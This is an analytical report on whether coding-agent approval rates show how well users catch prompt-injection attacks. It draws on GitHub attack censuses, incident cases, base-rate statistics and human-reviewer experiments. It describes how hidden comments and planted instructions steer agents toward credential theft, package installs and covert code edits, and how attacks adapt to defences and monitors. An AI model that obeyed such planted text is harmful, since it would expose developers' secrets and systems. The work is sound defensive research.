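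Both searches could miss many planted instructions because a list of known phrases does not match unusual wording. Khodayari and colleagues' list may also miss text in other languages. They add that a hostile site could show planted text only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to the archive's crawler. They therefore call their count a lower bound. Both sets of data are also at least nine months old, which is a long time given how quickly agents have spread.

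### Planted text on GitHub

GitHub is a more likely place to attack coding agents, because agents there read text from strangers and often hold credentials for the project. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, comments and pull requests. Two-thirds of these were created between June and September 2026, and the rest go back as far as August 2025.

The researchers first searched for keywords. In one month of data, 116 of the 123 candidates they reviewed were false alarms, many from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. So they looked instead for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents. Two language models sorted the results, a further check removed wording from projects' own templates, and the researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

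Nakibly and Babo confirmed 2,281 items with instructions for AI agents, or 16 per million items searched. Only 43 of these were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched. In two-thirds of the 2,281, projects were coordinating their own agents. Most of the others restricted what agents could do or steered the language and format of their output. They also searched the README files, which introduce a project to visitors, of the two million most-starred repositories. Four contained attacks, and two of these were renamed copies of the other two.

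The second model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the review by hand confirmed only 32 of them. The model had put another 11 real attacks in a different category. A count based on its labels would have been more than twenty times too high, which is a reason for caution about any total that comes straight from an automated detector.

Some of the 43 attacks are fairly mild. One account filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories, requiring any agent that took on the work to promote the account's projects first. Nakibly and Babo count this as an attack because it uses someone else's agent to benefit the account holder, but it is much less serious than stealing credentials. When they replayed all 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked when the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text before giving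 it to the models.

The census is the largest count, but it also has gaps. It covers only concealed text, so it leaves out attacks in visible titles, like the one on Cline, which had the worst outcome of the cases described here. The archive that supplied the older items is incomplete, and outsiders cannot search companies' private repositories.

A rate per million items also differs from a rate per session, because agents read some issues far more often than others. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, which adopted automated agents early and publicly.

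### What attackers ask agents to do

The argument for permission prompts depends on an attack eventually producing a command that an attentive person would refuse. The goals of the GitHub attacks partly support this assumption. In 19 of the 43, the attacker wanted credentials or other secrets, and sending those out is the kind of action a prompt is meant to catch. In another 16, the attacker wanted to use the agent's access for some other benefit, as in the eleven promotional issues.

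But 24 of the 43 addressed an agent that the project itself ran. Of these, 17 targeted agents that sort issues, five targeted agents in automated build and test systems, and two targeted agents that review code. Such agents typically start automatically when someone files an issue or proposes a change, so there is usually no user to ask for permission. Permission prompts could have affected at most the other 19 attacks, which addressed any agent that read the text.

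This split partly reflects where Nakibly and Babo looked. Project agents are often the first to read a new issue, so attackers who write in issues will tend to target them. Attackers who want to reach individual developers can use other routes, such as instruction files and code libraries, and some of those files are on private machines, where no census can find them. The true share of attacks that avoid users altogether could be well below 24 in 43.

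The cases vary in how much of a chance a user would have had to refuse:

| Case | Action sought | Chance for a user to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads folder | Install a package | Depends on the settings and on what the user had asked for |
| Cline | Install a package | None, since the agent ran unattended |
| Gemini CLI | Expose an access token | None, since the agent ran unattended |
| Private GitHub data | Read private data | None, since the settings permitted it |
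| Sentry error reports | Run code | Depends on the settings, and the command would look like part of a repair |
| Discord game bot | Add secret lines to a program | Only by reading the edit closely |

Even where a prompt would appear, a request to install a package usually looks routine. Forever Security caught the package in its customer's case because researchers had already identified it as malware, but the campaign behind it had gone largely unnoticed for about two years before that. In that time, a developer could have read the prompt carefully, looked up the package and still approved it.

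Context can give the user a better clue than the command, and most developers in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they consider it. According to Marc David, one of the firm's researchers said people start agents in the Downloads folder to tidy it or to work on a new file, and a request to install software would look odd during tidying. The Sentry demonstration gives no such clue, because the user has asked the agent to fix errors and the planted text looks like advice on fixing one.

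The Discord case is even harder to catch with a permission prompt, because the agent never needs to propose an unusual command. It only adds a few harmful lines to a program it was already going to edit. Someone who reads the whole edit might notice them, but someone who checks only that the agent is editing the right file would not.

Attackers can also look for agents whose users do not approve each command themselves. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* describes a demonstration by the AI Now Institute in which text planted in a code library led Claude Code and Codex to run harmful code while the agents were approving their own commands. Given the choice, an attacker has an obvious reason to target such an agent rather than one whose user reads every prompt.

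The premise is about half right. Attackers want the things that permission prompts protect, especially credentials and the ability to run code, but they often pursue them through agents that do not ask for permission or through actions that look like a normal part of the task. Closer attention from users would stop some of these attacks, but probably a smaller share than one would expect from the attackers' goals alone.

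### Attacks that nobody reports

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of attack is possible. The Cline case showed that text in a public issue can lead to thousands of compromised computers. Cases also show which channels attackers use and what they are after, which helps a company decide what to restrict.

Public reports of attacks are much less useful for estimating how often users refuse. A developer who rejects a strange command has suffered no harm and probably won't tell anyone. Successful attacks can also go unreported, because the victim may never notice them. The public record therefore lacks most of the refusals and an unknown share of the approvals.

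Suppose 100 attacks reach a permission prompt. If users refuse 90 and approve 10, and victims discover half of the approved attacks, the public record will contain five. If users refuse only 50, and victims discover one in ten of the approved attacks, the record will also contain five. Five reports would therefore be consistent with users refusing either 90% or 50% of attacks.

Thefts that disrupt nothing are the most likely to go unnoticed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes credential thefts that users never discovered. A copied password still works for its owner, who may notice nothing until someone else uses it. The planted text can also be hidden, as in the Gemini bug report, where it was invisible to anyone reading the page normally.

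Many of the published cases come from companies with something to sell. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, and Cornelißen points out that its report is also advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures. According to the report, about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. This figure counts customers rather than sessions, so one person could be enough for a company with thousands of employees to be included. Companies that buy monitoring for agents also probably use agents more than most. Tenet's figure of 2,388 is the number of organisations with a weakness that an attacker could use, not the number attacked.

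Security companies are often the only ones in a position to see an attack, and a commercial motive does not make their reports false, but it does affect what they publish. Successful demonstrations get press coverage and failed ones usually go unpublished, so the success rates in vendors' announcements are probably higher than the rates across all their researchers' attempts. Nakibly and Babo also work for a security company, Radware, but they found few attacks and released every finding with the reason for its label, so others can check their count.

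## Why a rate from ordinary use does not fix the rate under attack

Public reports leave out most of the attacks that users refuse. A company's approval logs record every refusal, but the overall approval rate doesn't measure how often users approve attacks, because it averages ordinary prompts and attack prompts together. Ordinary prompts are so much more common that the rate would hardly change if users went from refusing every attack to approving every one.

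### The approval rate as an average

The average has a simple formula:

A = (1 − q)·b + q·m

A is the overall approval rate. The prevalence, q, is the share of prompts that contain an attack, meaning that the command on the screen serves an outsider. Users approve a share b of the ordinary prompts and a share m of the attack prompts. Approving an attack means missing it, so m is also the users' miss rate, and 1 − m is their catch rate.

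Suppose that users approve 97% of ordinary prompts and that one prompt in 100,000 contains an attack. A million prompts then include 10 attacks, and the overall rate depends on the users' response to those 10 as follows:

| Response to attacks | Attacks stopped, out of 10 | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users refuse all | 10 | 96.99903% |
| Users refuse 90% | 9 | 96.99913% |
| Users refuse 10% | 1 | 96.99993% |
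| Users approve all | 0 | 97.00003% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 0.001 percentage points. A company that rounds to the nearest whole number would publish 97% in all four cases.

The prevalence q is an assumption here, because nobody has measured how often attacks reach a permission prompt. The GitHub census counted attacks per item, and most of what agents read leads to no prompt. An exact figure is unnecessary, because approving every attack instead of none raises the approval rate A by exactly q. Even if attacks were ten times as common as in the example, that increase would be only 0.01 percentage points.

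A 97% approval rate puts a limit on m only if attacks are very common. Users refuse 3 prompts in 100, so if no more than 3 in 100 contain an attack, every attack could be among the refusals. If 10 in 100 contained one, users must have approved at least 7 of those 10, because they refused only 3 prompts in total. The incident reports and the censuses contain no evidence of attacks on that scale in ordinary work.

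An analyst could try to run the formula backwards and solve for the miss rate:

m = (A − (1 − q)·b) / q

Dividing by such a small q magnifies any error in b about 100,000 times. To learn m to within ten percentage points, the analyst would need to know b to within 0.0001 percentage points. Claude Code's published approval rate rose by four percentage points between March and August, 4,000 times the largest effect attacks could have had in the example.

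### Two reviewers with the same record

A perfect reviewer would read and understand every command and refuse exactly those the user would not want. If just under 3% of the agent's ordinary commands deserved refusal because they were wasteful or wrong, this reviewer would approve 97% of prompts and stop all 10 attacks in the million.

Someone who never reads the prompts might still refuse 3% of them for reasons unrelated to the command, such as pressing the wrong key or wanting to stop the agent and type a new instruction. Their approval rate would also be 97%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a 2000 paper on software that watches computers for break-ins, uses a similar random detector as a minimum standard. A detector that raises an alarm on a random half of all events catches half of the intrusions and wrongly flags half of everything else. Similarly,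 someone who refuses 3% of prompts at random stops 3% of attacks, which here means stopping about one attack for every three million prompts.

We can't conclude from a high approval rate alone that people approve commands without reading them, or that the commands they approved were safe. A perfect reviewer who reads every command would also have a high approval rate if most of the commands were safe, and someone who never reads them would approve them whether or not they were safe.

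Real users are more varied than these two extremes. Some read carefully but can't tell what a command will do, because the prompt shows the command and not its effects, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out. Others control the agent by watching its output and interrupting it when needed, and Wu and colleagues found that developers who do this review its approval requests less closely.

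### The rejected plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, and this rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. A rejection rate depends on both how many items are objectionable and how reliably users notice the problems. Suppose users notice 90% of objectionable plans and commands alike. They would reject 39% of plans if 43% were objectionable, and 3% of commands if 3.3% were. The gap would then come entirely from plans being objectionable more often, with users equally attentive to both.

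Differences in attention could also explain the gap. If users notice everything they dislike in a plan but only half of the objectionable commands, the same two rates appear when 39% of plans and 6% of commands are objectionable. Neither set of figures is absurd. If users noticed only one objectionable command in ten, 30% of commands would have to be objectionable, which fits poorly with Anthropic's view that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

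The plan screen also encourages rejections. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists more than one way to approve a plan but only one way to decline it. The user selects "No, keep planning" and tells Claude what to change. A user who likes the plan but wants one more test chooses the same option as a user who has spotted a danger. If every rejection led to a revision that the user eventually approved, a 39% rejection rate would mean about two revisions for every three approved plans, which would be normal for any kind of drafting.

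A cleaner test of attention would be to plant the same fault in a plan and in a command, then count how many users notice it in each.

### Why a longer log would not settle it

Sampling error alone makes it hard to resolve the uncertainty by collecting more data. With a million independent prompts, a 97% approval rate has a standard error of about 0.017 percentage points, which is 17 times the entire range in the example. Reducing the error to a tenth of that range would take about 29 billion prompts. Even then, the analyst would know only A. The formula would still contain three unknown quantities, and more prompts of the same kind would not separate them unless somebody could tell which prompts contained attacks.

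Axelsson described the underlying problem as the base-rate fallacy, the habit of ignoring how common something is when judging evidence for it. His introductory example is a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The test is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who have the disease test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

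He then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Intrusions account for 2 records in 100,000. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is genuine:

P(intrusion | alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

In this formula, p is the prevalence of intrusions, d is the detector's catch rate and f is its false alarm rate. With a perfect catch rate and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of alarms are genuine. If the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do. He assumed these figures and called for real measurements to replace them.

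Axelsson also calculated the chance that an event is harmless when it triggers no alarm. That chance stays close to 100% whatever the catch rate, because nearly all events are harmless. He called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse, and it applies to approvals too. If users in the earlier example approve all 10 attacks, about 99.999% of the commands they approve are still harmless. So a company could accurately report that virtually everything its users approve is safe, even if those users never stop an attack.

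It is hard to remedy this by searching the logs for attacks with an automated detector, as Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) show in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or abnormal agents in records of tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of sessions in practice.

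They then calculated how some detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. One detector scored 0.879 at ranking attacked sessions above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacked, and about 250 if 0.1% were. The number of false alerts also depended on which harmless sessions the test included, because the detector flagged 12% of the plainly benign ones and 39% of those designed to look suspicious.

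A monitor released by Meta, which asks a language model whether each action serves the user's goal, ranked sessions better on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks and attacks. Run on an open model, it flagged 90% of the hijacked sessions but also 17% of the harmless ones, so at a 2% attack rate fewer than one alert in ten would be genuine. With a stronger commercial model, about a third of alerts would be genuine. Abbasi and colleagues scored finished sessions and assumed an attacker who does not adapt to the detector, so these figures may overstate the monitor's performance.

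People can check the alerts by hand, as Nakibly and Babo did for GitHub, and a company with enough reviewers could collect confirmed attacks, but the collection would not include attacks the detector missed. The attacks a detector recognises are probably the more obvious ones, which users are also more likely to refuse, so a catch rate calculated from them would tend to be too high.

### Attackers and users both adapt

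Even if a company managed to label every past attack correctly, the labels would describe attackers who faced the defences of that period. Both q and m could change when the defences change.

Axelsson raised this problem for commercial intrusion detectors, arguing that their rules would not stay secret and that more skilled attackers would vary their techniques to avoid them. In an evaluation for DARPA, a US military research agency, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) wrote that a sound prediction would require knowing how the system behaves both undisturbed and under attack, and records from ordinary use cover only the undisturbed behavior.

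Defences for language models have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of whose original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A smaller study of agents, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found attack success rates of up to 50% against defences that had done well on a fixed set of attacks.

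In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue that people had misread fixed tests as measuring resistance to attackers, when they measured only resistance to known attacks. An approval log is even weaker evidence, because it contains hardly any attacks, known or adapted. Adapted attacks do not always succeed, though. Narisetty and colleagues also tested a defence that checks each tool call against fixed rules outside the model. It cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test was small, using one weak model and one attack template, so a more determined attacker might do better.

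Removing permission prompts also changes the defence that attackers face. An attacker who targets users in Manual mode currently risks having a strange-looking command refused. If a company removed the prompts without replacing them, that risk would disappear, and attackers could use commands that had been too conspicuous to try. More attackers might then find the effort worthwhile, which would raise q as well as m. If an automated reviewer replaced the user, attackers would have a reason to study what it allows. An attack rate recorded while users were answering prompts may be low partly because of the prompts, although many of the GitHub attacks already addressed agents that run without a user.

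Users may change too, because people get worse at spotting things that rarely occur. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails to process in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020), a survey of research on how attackers deceive people, says this result creates a dilemma, because when automated filters remove most attacks, the few that remain are more likely to fool someone.

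*A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) reports that the experiment had only 30 participants, all undergraduates. If they were divided equally among the three rates, the 1% result is based on about 30 attack emails. Judging an email also differs from judging a shell command. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that the miss rate can depend on the prevalence, so m measured at one value of q may not hold at another.

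Showing fewer harmless prompts has the opposite effect, because attacks then make up a larger share of what users see, but the effect may be modest. If a sandbox removed 99% of the harmless prompts in the example and none of the attacks, users would see 10 attacks among roughly 10,000 prompts. They would have far less to read, which should reduce fatigue, but only 0.1% of the prompts would be attacks, a tenth of the lowest rate that Sawyer and Hancock tested.

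### When a prompt is worth its cost

Users don't have to catch most attacks for permission prompts to be worthwhile. Compared with letting every command run, prompts pay for themselves when the harm they prevent exceeds the cost of the interruptions. Per prompt, the condition is:

q·(1 − m)·H > k

H is the average harm from an attack that succeeds, and k is the average cost of one interruption. Suppose that answering a prompt takes ten seconds of a developer's time at 72 dollars an hour, or 20 cents. A million prompts then cost 200,000 dollars. The table gives the harm per attack, in dollars, above which they are worth it:

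| Prevalence | Users catch 10% of attacks | Users catch 90% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 prompts | 20,000 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 prompts | 200,000 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 prompts | 2,000,000 | 220,000 |

The harm from a stolen credential could fall almost anywhere in this range, depending on what the credential gives access to. So the same company, with the same 97% approval rate, could be right either to keep its prompts or to drop them.

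Records from ordinary use measure the burden on users fairly well. They contain the number of prompts and can show how long users take to answer. Researchers can also measure this burden in experiments. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares rules written by users, approval of each action and automated review by the total time people spend intervening. It also measures how much unrequested action each arrangement blocks. But the simulated agent exceeds its instructions without an outside attacker, so those results cannot supply m for an attack either.

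Lost time is only part of k. Trębacz and colleagues point out that users frustrated by approvals switch to Codex's Full Access mode, in which the sandbox no longer blocks data theft or malicious code. k therefore also includes the loss of security when a prompt drives someone to that mode. The formula also leaves out a benefit of prompts, which is that users sometimes stop the agent's own mistakes. We can learn more about those mistakes than about attacks from records of ordinary use, because mistakes happen without an attacker.

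The records do not include q, m or H, and two of these depend on details that are missing from a count of approvals. Salerno and colleagues note that an agent will usually look for another way to finish the job after a refusal, so one attack can produce several prompts. If a user has a 90% chance of refusing each of three attempts, independently, the attack still succeeds 27% of the time. The catch rate should therefore be measured for the whole attack rather than for each prompt. The harm depends on what the user can undo, which is one reason Wu and colleagues recommend checkpoints and rollback for actions as well as code.

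A similar choice arises in intrusion detection. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative. Companies that build coding agents also have more than two options, and they now favour letting an automated reviewer answer most prompts.

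For that option, the comparison depends instead on how many more or fewer attacks the reviewer catches than users would, and on how many interruptions it saves. A reviewer that catches more attacks than users is better on both counts, whatever the approval rate. If it catches fewer, the answer again depends on q and H. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The approval rate doesn't show whether many users are that careful.

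### What a very high rate does suggest

Anthropic's inference still has some merit. Approval fatigue is plausible when the answer is almost always the same, and someone who approves out of habit will probably approve some attacks too. On this view, a 97% approval rate in ordinary use is a warning sign, even though it doesn't measure how often people approve attacks.

Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in a warning system by the time half of its alarms are false. In the worked example, 99,999 of 100,000 permission prompts involve no attack. The comparison is loose because a permission prompt is a request, not an alarm, but people have little reason to stay alert when the right answer is nearly always yes. The rarity of attacks therefore makes the approval rate uninformative about m and is also a reason to expect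 m to be high.

A run of approvals is stronger evidence of habit when more of the commands deserved refusal. Suppose a developer approves 100 prompts in a row. If 3% of the agent's commands are objectionable, a fully attentive developer would approve all 100 only about 5% of the time, while one who never reads them would always do so. The run would then be good evidence of inattention. If only one command in 1,000 is objectionable, the attentive developer would approve all 100 about 90% of the time, so the run would be almost no evidence of inattention. As agents improve and propose fewer bad commands, a high approval rate becomes weaker evidence of habit.

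Response times would help show whether users read commands before approving them, because nobody can read a long command in a third of a second. A company could also have experts judge how many commands in a random sample deserved refusal, and compare their judgements with what users did. Anthropic's August article reports neither. With both, records from ordinary use could provide convincing evidence that many users approve routine commands without reading them.

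The miss rate also depends on how people who approve commands out of habit react to an unusual one, which the logs cannot show. Suppose that people answer 80% of attack prompts out of habit and the other 20% attentively, and that attentive people refuse 90% of attacks. If an unusual command makes half of the habitual users refuse, the overall catch rate is 58%. If it makes none of them refuse, the catch rate is 18%. The ordinary approvals could be identical in both cases. To find out which rate is closer to the truth, researchers have to show dangerous commands to people who are busy with something else, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

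## Experiments on people who approve commands

Before making its automated reviewer the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how often paid testers refused a dangerous command. The result is much better evidence of how often people catch dangerous commands than any approval log, although the testers were not under attack and had little to lose.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what was presented to them as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

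Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Sampling error alone would put the true figure between about 11.5% and 15.7%. Anthropic also ran auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company published the number of commands that only the tester or only auto mode stopped, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

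| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode and the testers together stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they did worst on the commands where a second check would have been most useful. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. A user who saw only a few prompts a day might do better on those, but the study did not test this.

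Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused ordinary commands or how often auto mode blocked harmless ones in the same sessions. Catch rates are hard to judge without those numbers, because a reviewer that refused everything would catch every threat. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts in ordinary work. The testers' refusal rate of 13.6% is well above that, which suggests that some of them recognised the danger, though the two figures come from different people doing different work.

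Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have got that far because they approved things quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous command. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat throughout, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise.

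About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even at the start of a session. If everyone had stayed as alert as they were early on, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Fatigue within a session explains a small part of the misses, and showing people fewer prompts would not by itself make them reliable reviewers. The testers may, however, have already been fatigued when the study began, with habits formed in earlier work with coding agents.

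### Which way the study's limits push

Some features of the study probably made the testers look less careful than developers are at work. They had no code, passwords or customers of their own at risk, and they may have assumed that nobody would let them do real harm in a test environment. Experiments in which people search images for rare objects suggest that people find more when more is at stake. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards helped people find rare targets, although a target's rarity had a stronger effect than its reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also links better detection to how much people care about the task. Developers also know their own projects, so they can recognise an unfamiliar server address that a tester in a borrowed project would have no reason to question.

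On the other hand, the command tested was clearly dangerous. An attacker would rather use one that looks routine, and people find disguised threats harder to spot. In *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?*, participants were least accurate on the fraudulent emails that most resembled ordinary ones. If the same holds for commands, developers would catch fewer than 13.6% of well-disguised attacks, other things being equal.

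The study also contained no planted instructions. The dangerous command appeared without any lead-up, so it probably did not fit the work around it. Two-thirds of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said that a poor fit makes them less likely to grant a request. In a real prompt injection, the attacker has already misled the agent, which may present the command as the next step of a repair. The agent might also behave oddly for several steps beforehand, giving an alert user more chances to notice. But Li and colleagues found in 2026 that people rarely notice when a compromised agent is deceiving them, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

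The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the effect of this is harder to determine. It could have made them more careful in general, or made them hurry to finish the coding task they expected to be judged on.

Anthropic had an interest in a low score for people and a high one for auto mode, because it was about to make auto mode the default. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which leaves less room for bias in the counting than in the choice of commands, which Anthropic has not published. Choosing the kinds of action that auto mode's designers had in mind would raise auto mode's score, though it wouldn't obviously lower the testers'. Auto mode's 89% therefore deserves more suspicion than the testers' 13.6%. It is also unclear who the testers were. Anthropic's text describes them as professional testers, but a chart caption that Willison transcribed describes them as developers,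 and the two groups may differ in how well they can read a shell command.

These biases don't all shift the result in the same direction, and nobody can estimate their combined effect precisely. But even if developers working in their own projects caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still approve about 59% of them.

### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

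People who approve commands look much better in data from a public browser game. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, written by the game's author, analyses more than 40,000 runs in which players approved or denied an imaginary coding agent's commands under time pressure. The runs contained 409,000 decisions, about ten per run. Roughly 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66.3% of those.

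About 7% of players approved every command, and 35.2% caught every threat, which meant catching three or four in an average run. Many of those who caught every threat did so by refusing too much. Only 20.8% of all players caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

The type of threat made a large difference:

| Type of threat | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
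| Lasting changes to settings or scheduled tasks | 23.8% |
| Sending data out, or running code from outside | 33.4% |
| Reading files beyond the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Players were best at spotting commands that wreck a machine. They were about three times as likely to miss commands that expose credentials, and attackers sought credentials in 19 of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub. If this pattern holds outside the game, a catch rate measured on destructive commands would overstate how well people stop credential theft.

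The threat that players missed most often, in 64.7% of cases, was a request to run one of the project's own scripts. The command looked ordinary, but the script sent data to an outside server. Players missed the three threats that relied on a familiar script name 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. In the most-missed case, the agent's history displayed the script's contents just above the prompt, so showing people the relevant facts may not be enough, at least when they are being timed.

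Players also blocked many harmless requests, including 59% of those to use an internal source for code packages and 45% of those to clear out old build files. Some of the game's labels were debatable. Just under half of players approved a request to read a shell settings file, where some developers store passwords and others store nothing sensitive. The game counted these approvals as misses, though a player who keeps no secrets there might reasonably have considered the request harmless.

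The author acknowledges that this was a short game, not an academic study, that the time pressure was artificial, and that threats were far more common than in real work. Players also knew they were there to spot threats, and many presumably came because they were already interested in the subject. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again near the end of a run. Fatigue might explain the rise, but the author notes that players may also have rushed to fit in more commands before time ran out.

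### Why 66% and 14% are not comparable

How many threats people catch depends partly on how readily they refuse anything, and the two settings encouraged very different habits. The results therefore don't show that the game's players were five times as good at recognising danger as Anthropic's testers.

Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Sensitivity is a person's ability to tell threats from harmless items. The criterion is how much evidence they need before they call something a threat. A common measure of sensitivity is:

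d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the catch rate, F is the false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that a reviewer refuses), and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If the game's players refused 20% of harmless commands, their catch rate of 66.3% would give them a sensitivity of 0.42 + 0.84, or 1.26. Someone with the same sensitivity who was much more reluctant to refuse, and caught only 13.6% of threats, would refuse just 0.9% of harmless commands. The same developer could therefore produce both catch rates by refusing commands more readily in a game full of threats than at work, where nearly every command is safe.

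The 20% false alarm rate is an assumption, because neither source gives an overall rate, so the calculation doesn't show that the two groups were equally able. Many of Anthropic's testers may not have read the command at all, in which case their criterion had little effect on their decisions. The two groups were also given different commands, and Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish, while the game's players had nothing else to do.

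Results probably depend a great deal on what participants know about their role. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants read beforehand that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", and they went through 18 actions in about 15 minutes. This kind of study is good for comparing forms of approval, but it measures people's judgement when they are paying attention, so it is likely to overstate what they catch when a prompt interrupts another task. Participants in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* refused 45% of unsafe requests under a conventional prompt, a rate between those in the game and Anthropic's study.

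Experiments with hostile web pages come closer to prompt injection. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed 16 tasks on websites with manipulative designs, eight alone and eight while overseeing an agent called Operator. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which summarizes work on overseeing such agents, oversight helps people avoid manipulative designs but narrows their attention and adds mental effort. These experiments are still an imperfect model of an attack on a coding agent, because manipulative designs also work on people and are visible to them, while planted instructions are aimed at the agent and may be invisible to its user.

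### People miss what they seldom see

The share of threats was 34% in the game, but in real work it may be one prompt in 100,000 or fewer. Many experiments suggest that this difference alone would lower the catch rate, because people miss targets more often when they are rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made the effect widely known with *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Participants searched cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained a target, and 30% when only 1% did.

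Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), repeated the experiment with a twist. Twenty young adults looked for tools among toys, birds, clothes and fruit, and half of them could press a key to take back their previous answer. Miss rates depended on how common the tools were:

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
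|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Prevalence had no reliable effect on people who could correct themselves. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many of the misses were slips in which people saw the tool but had already pressed the key for "nothing there" out of habit. This suggests that a coding agent could wait a few seconds before running an approved command, so that users can take back an approval they regret. The delay would help only users who had noticed the problem, though, and Anthropic's study doesn't show how many of the 910 approvals were such slips.

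The effect also appears among professionals doing their ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The researchers acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but they expected radiologists to try harder when the patients seemed real, which would have narrowed the gap.

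Most of these experiments use targets that appear at least about 1% of the time, which is still far above any plausible rate of attacks on coding agents. In a phone game about airport security, players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Even a rate of 0.15% is 150 times as high as one in 100,000.

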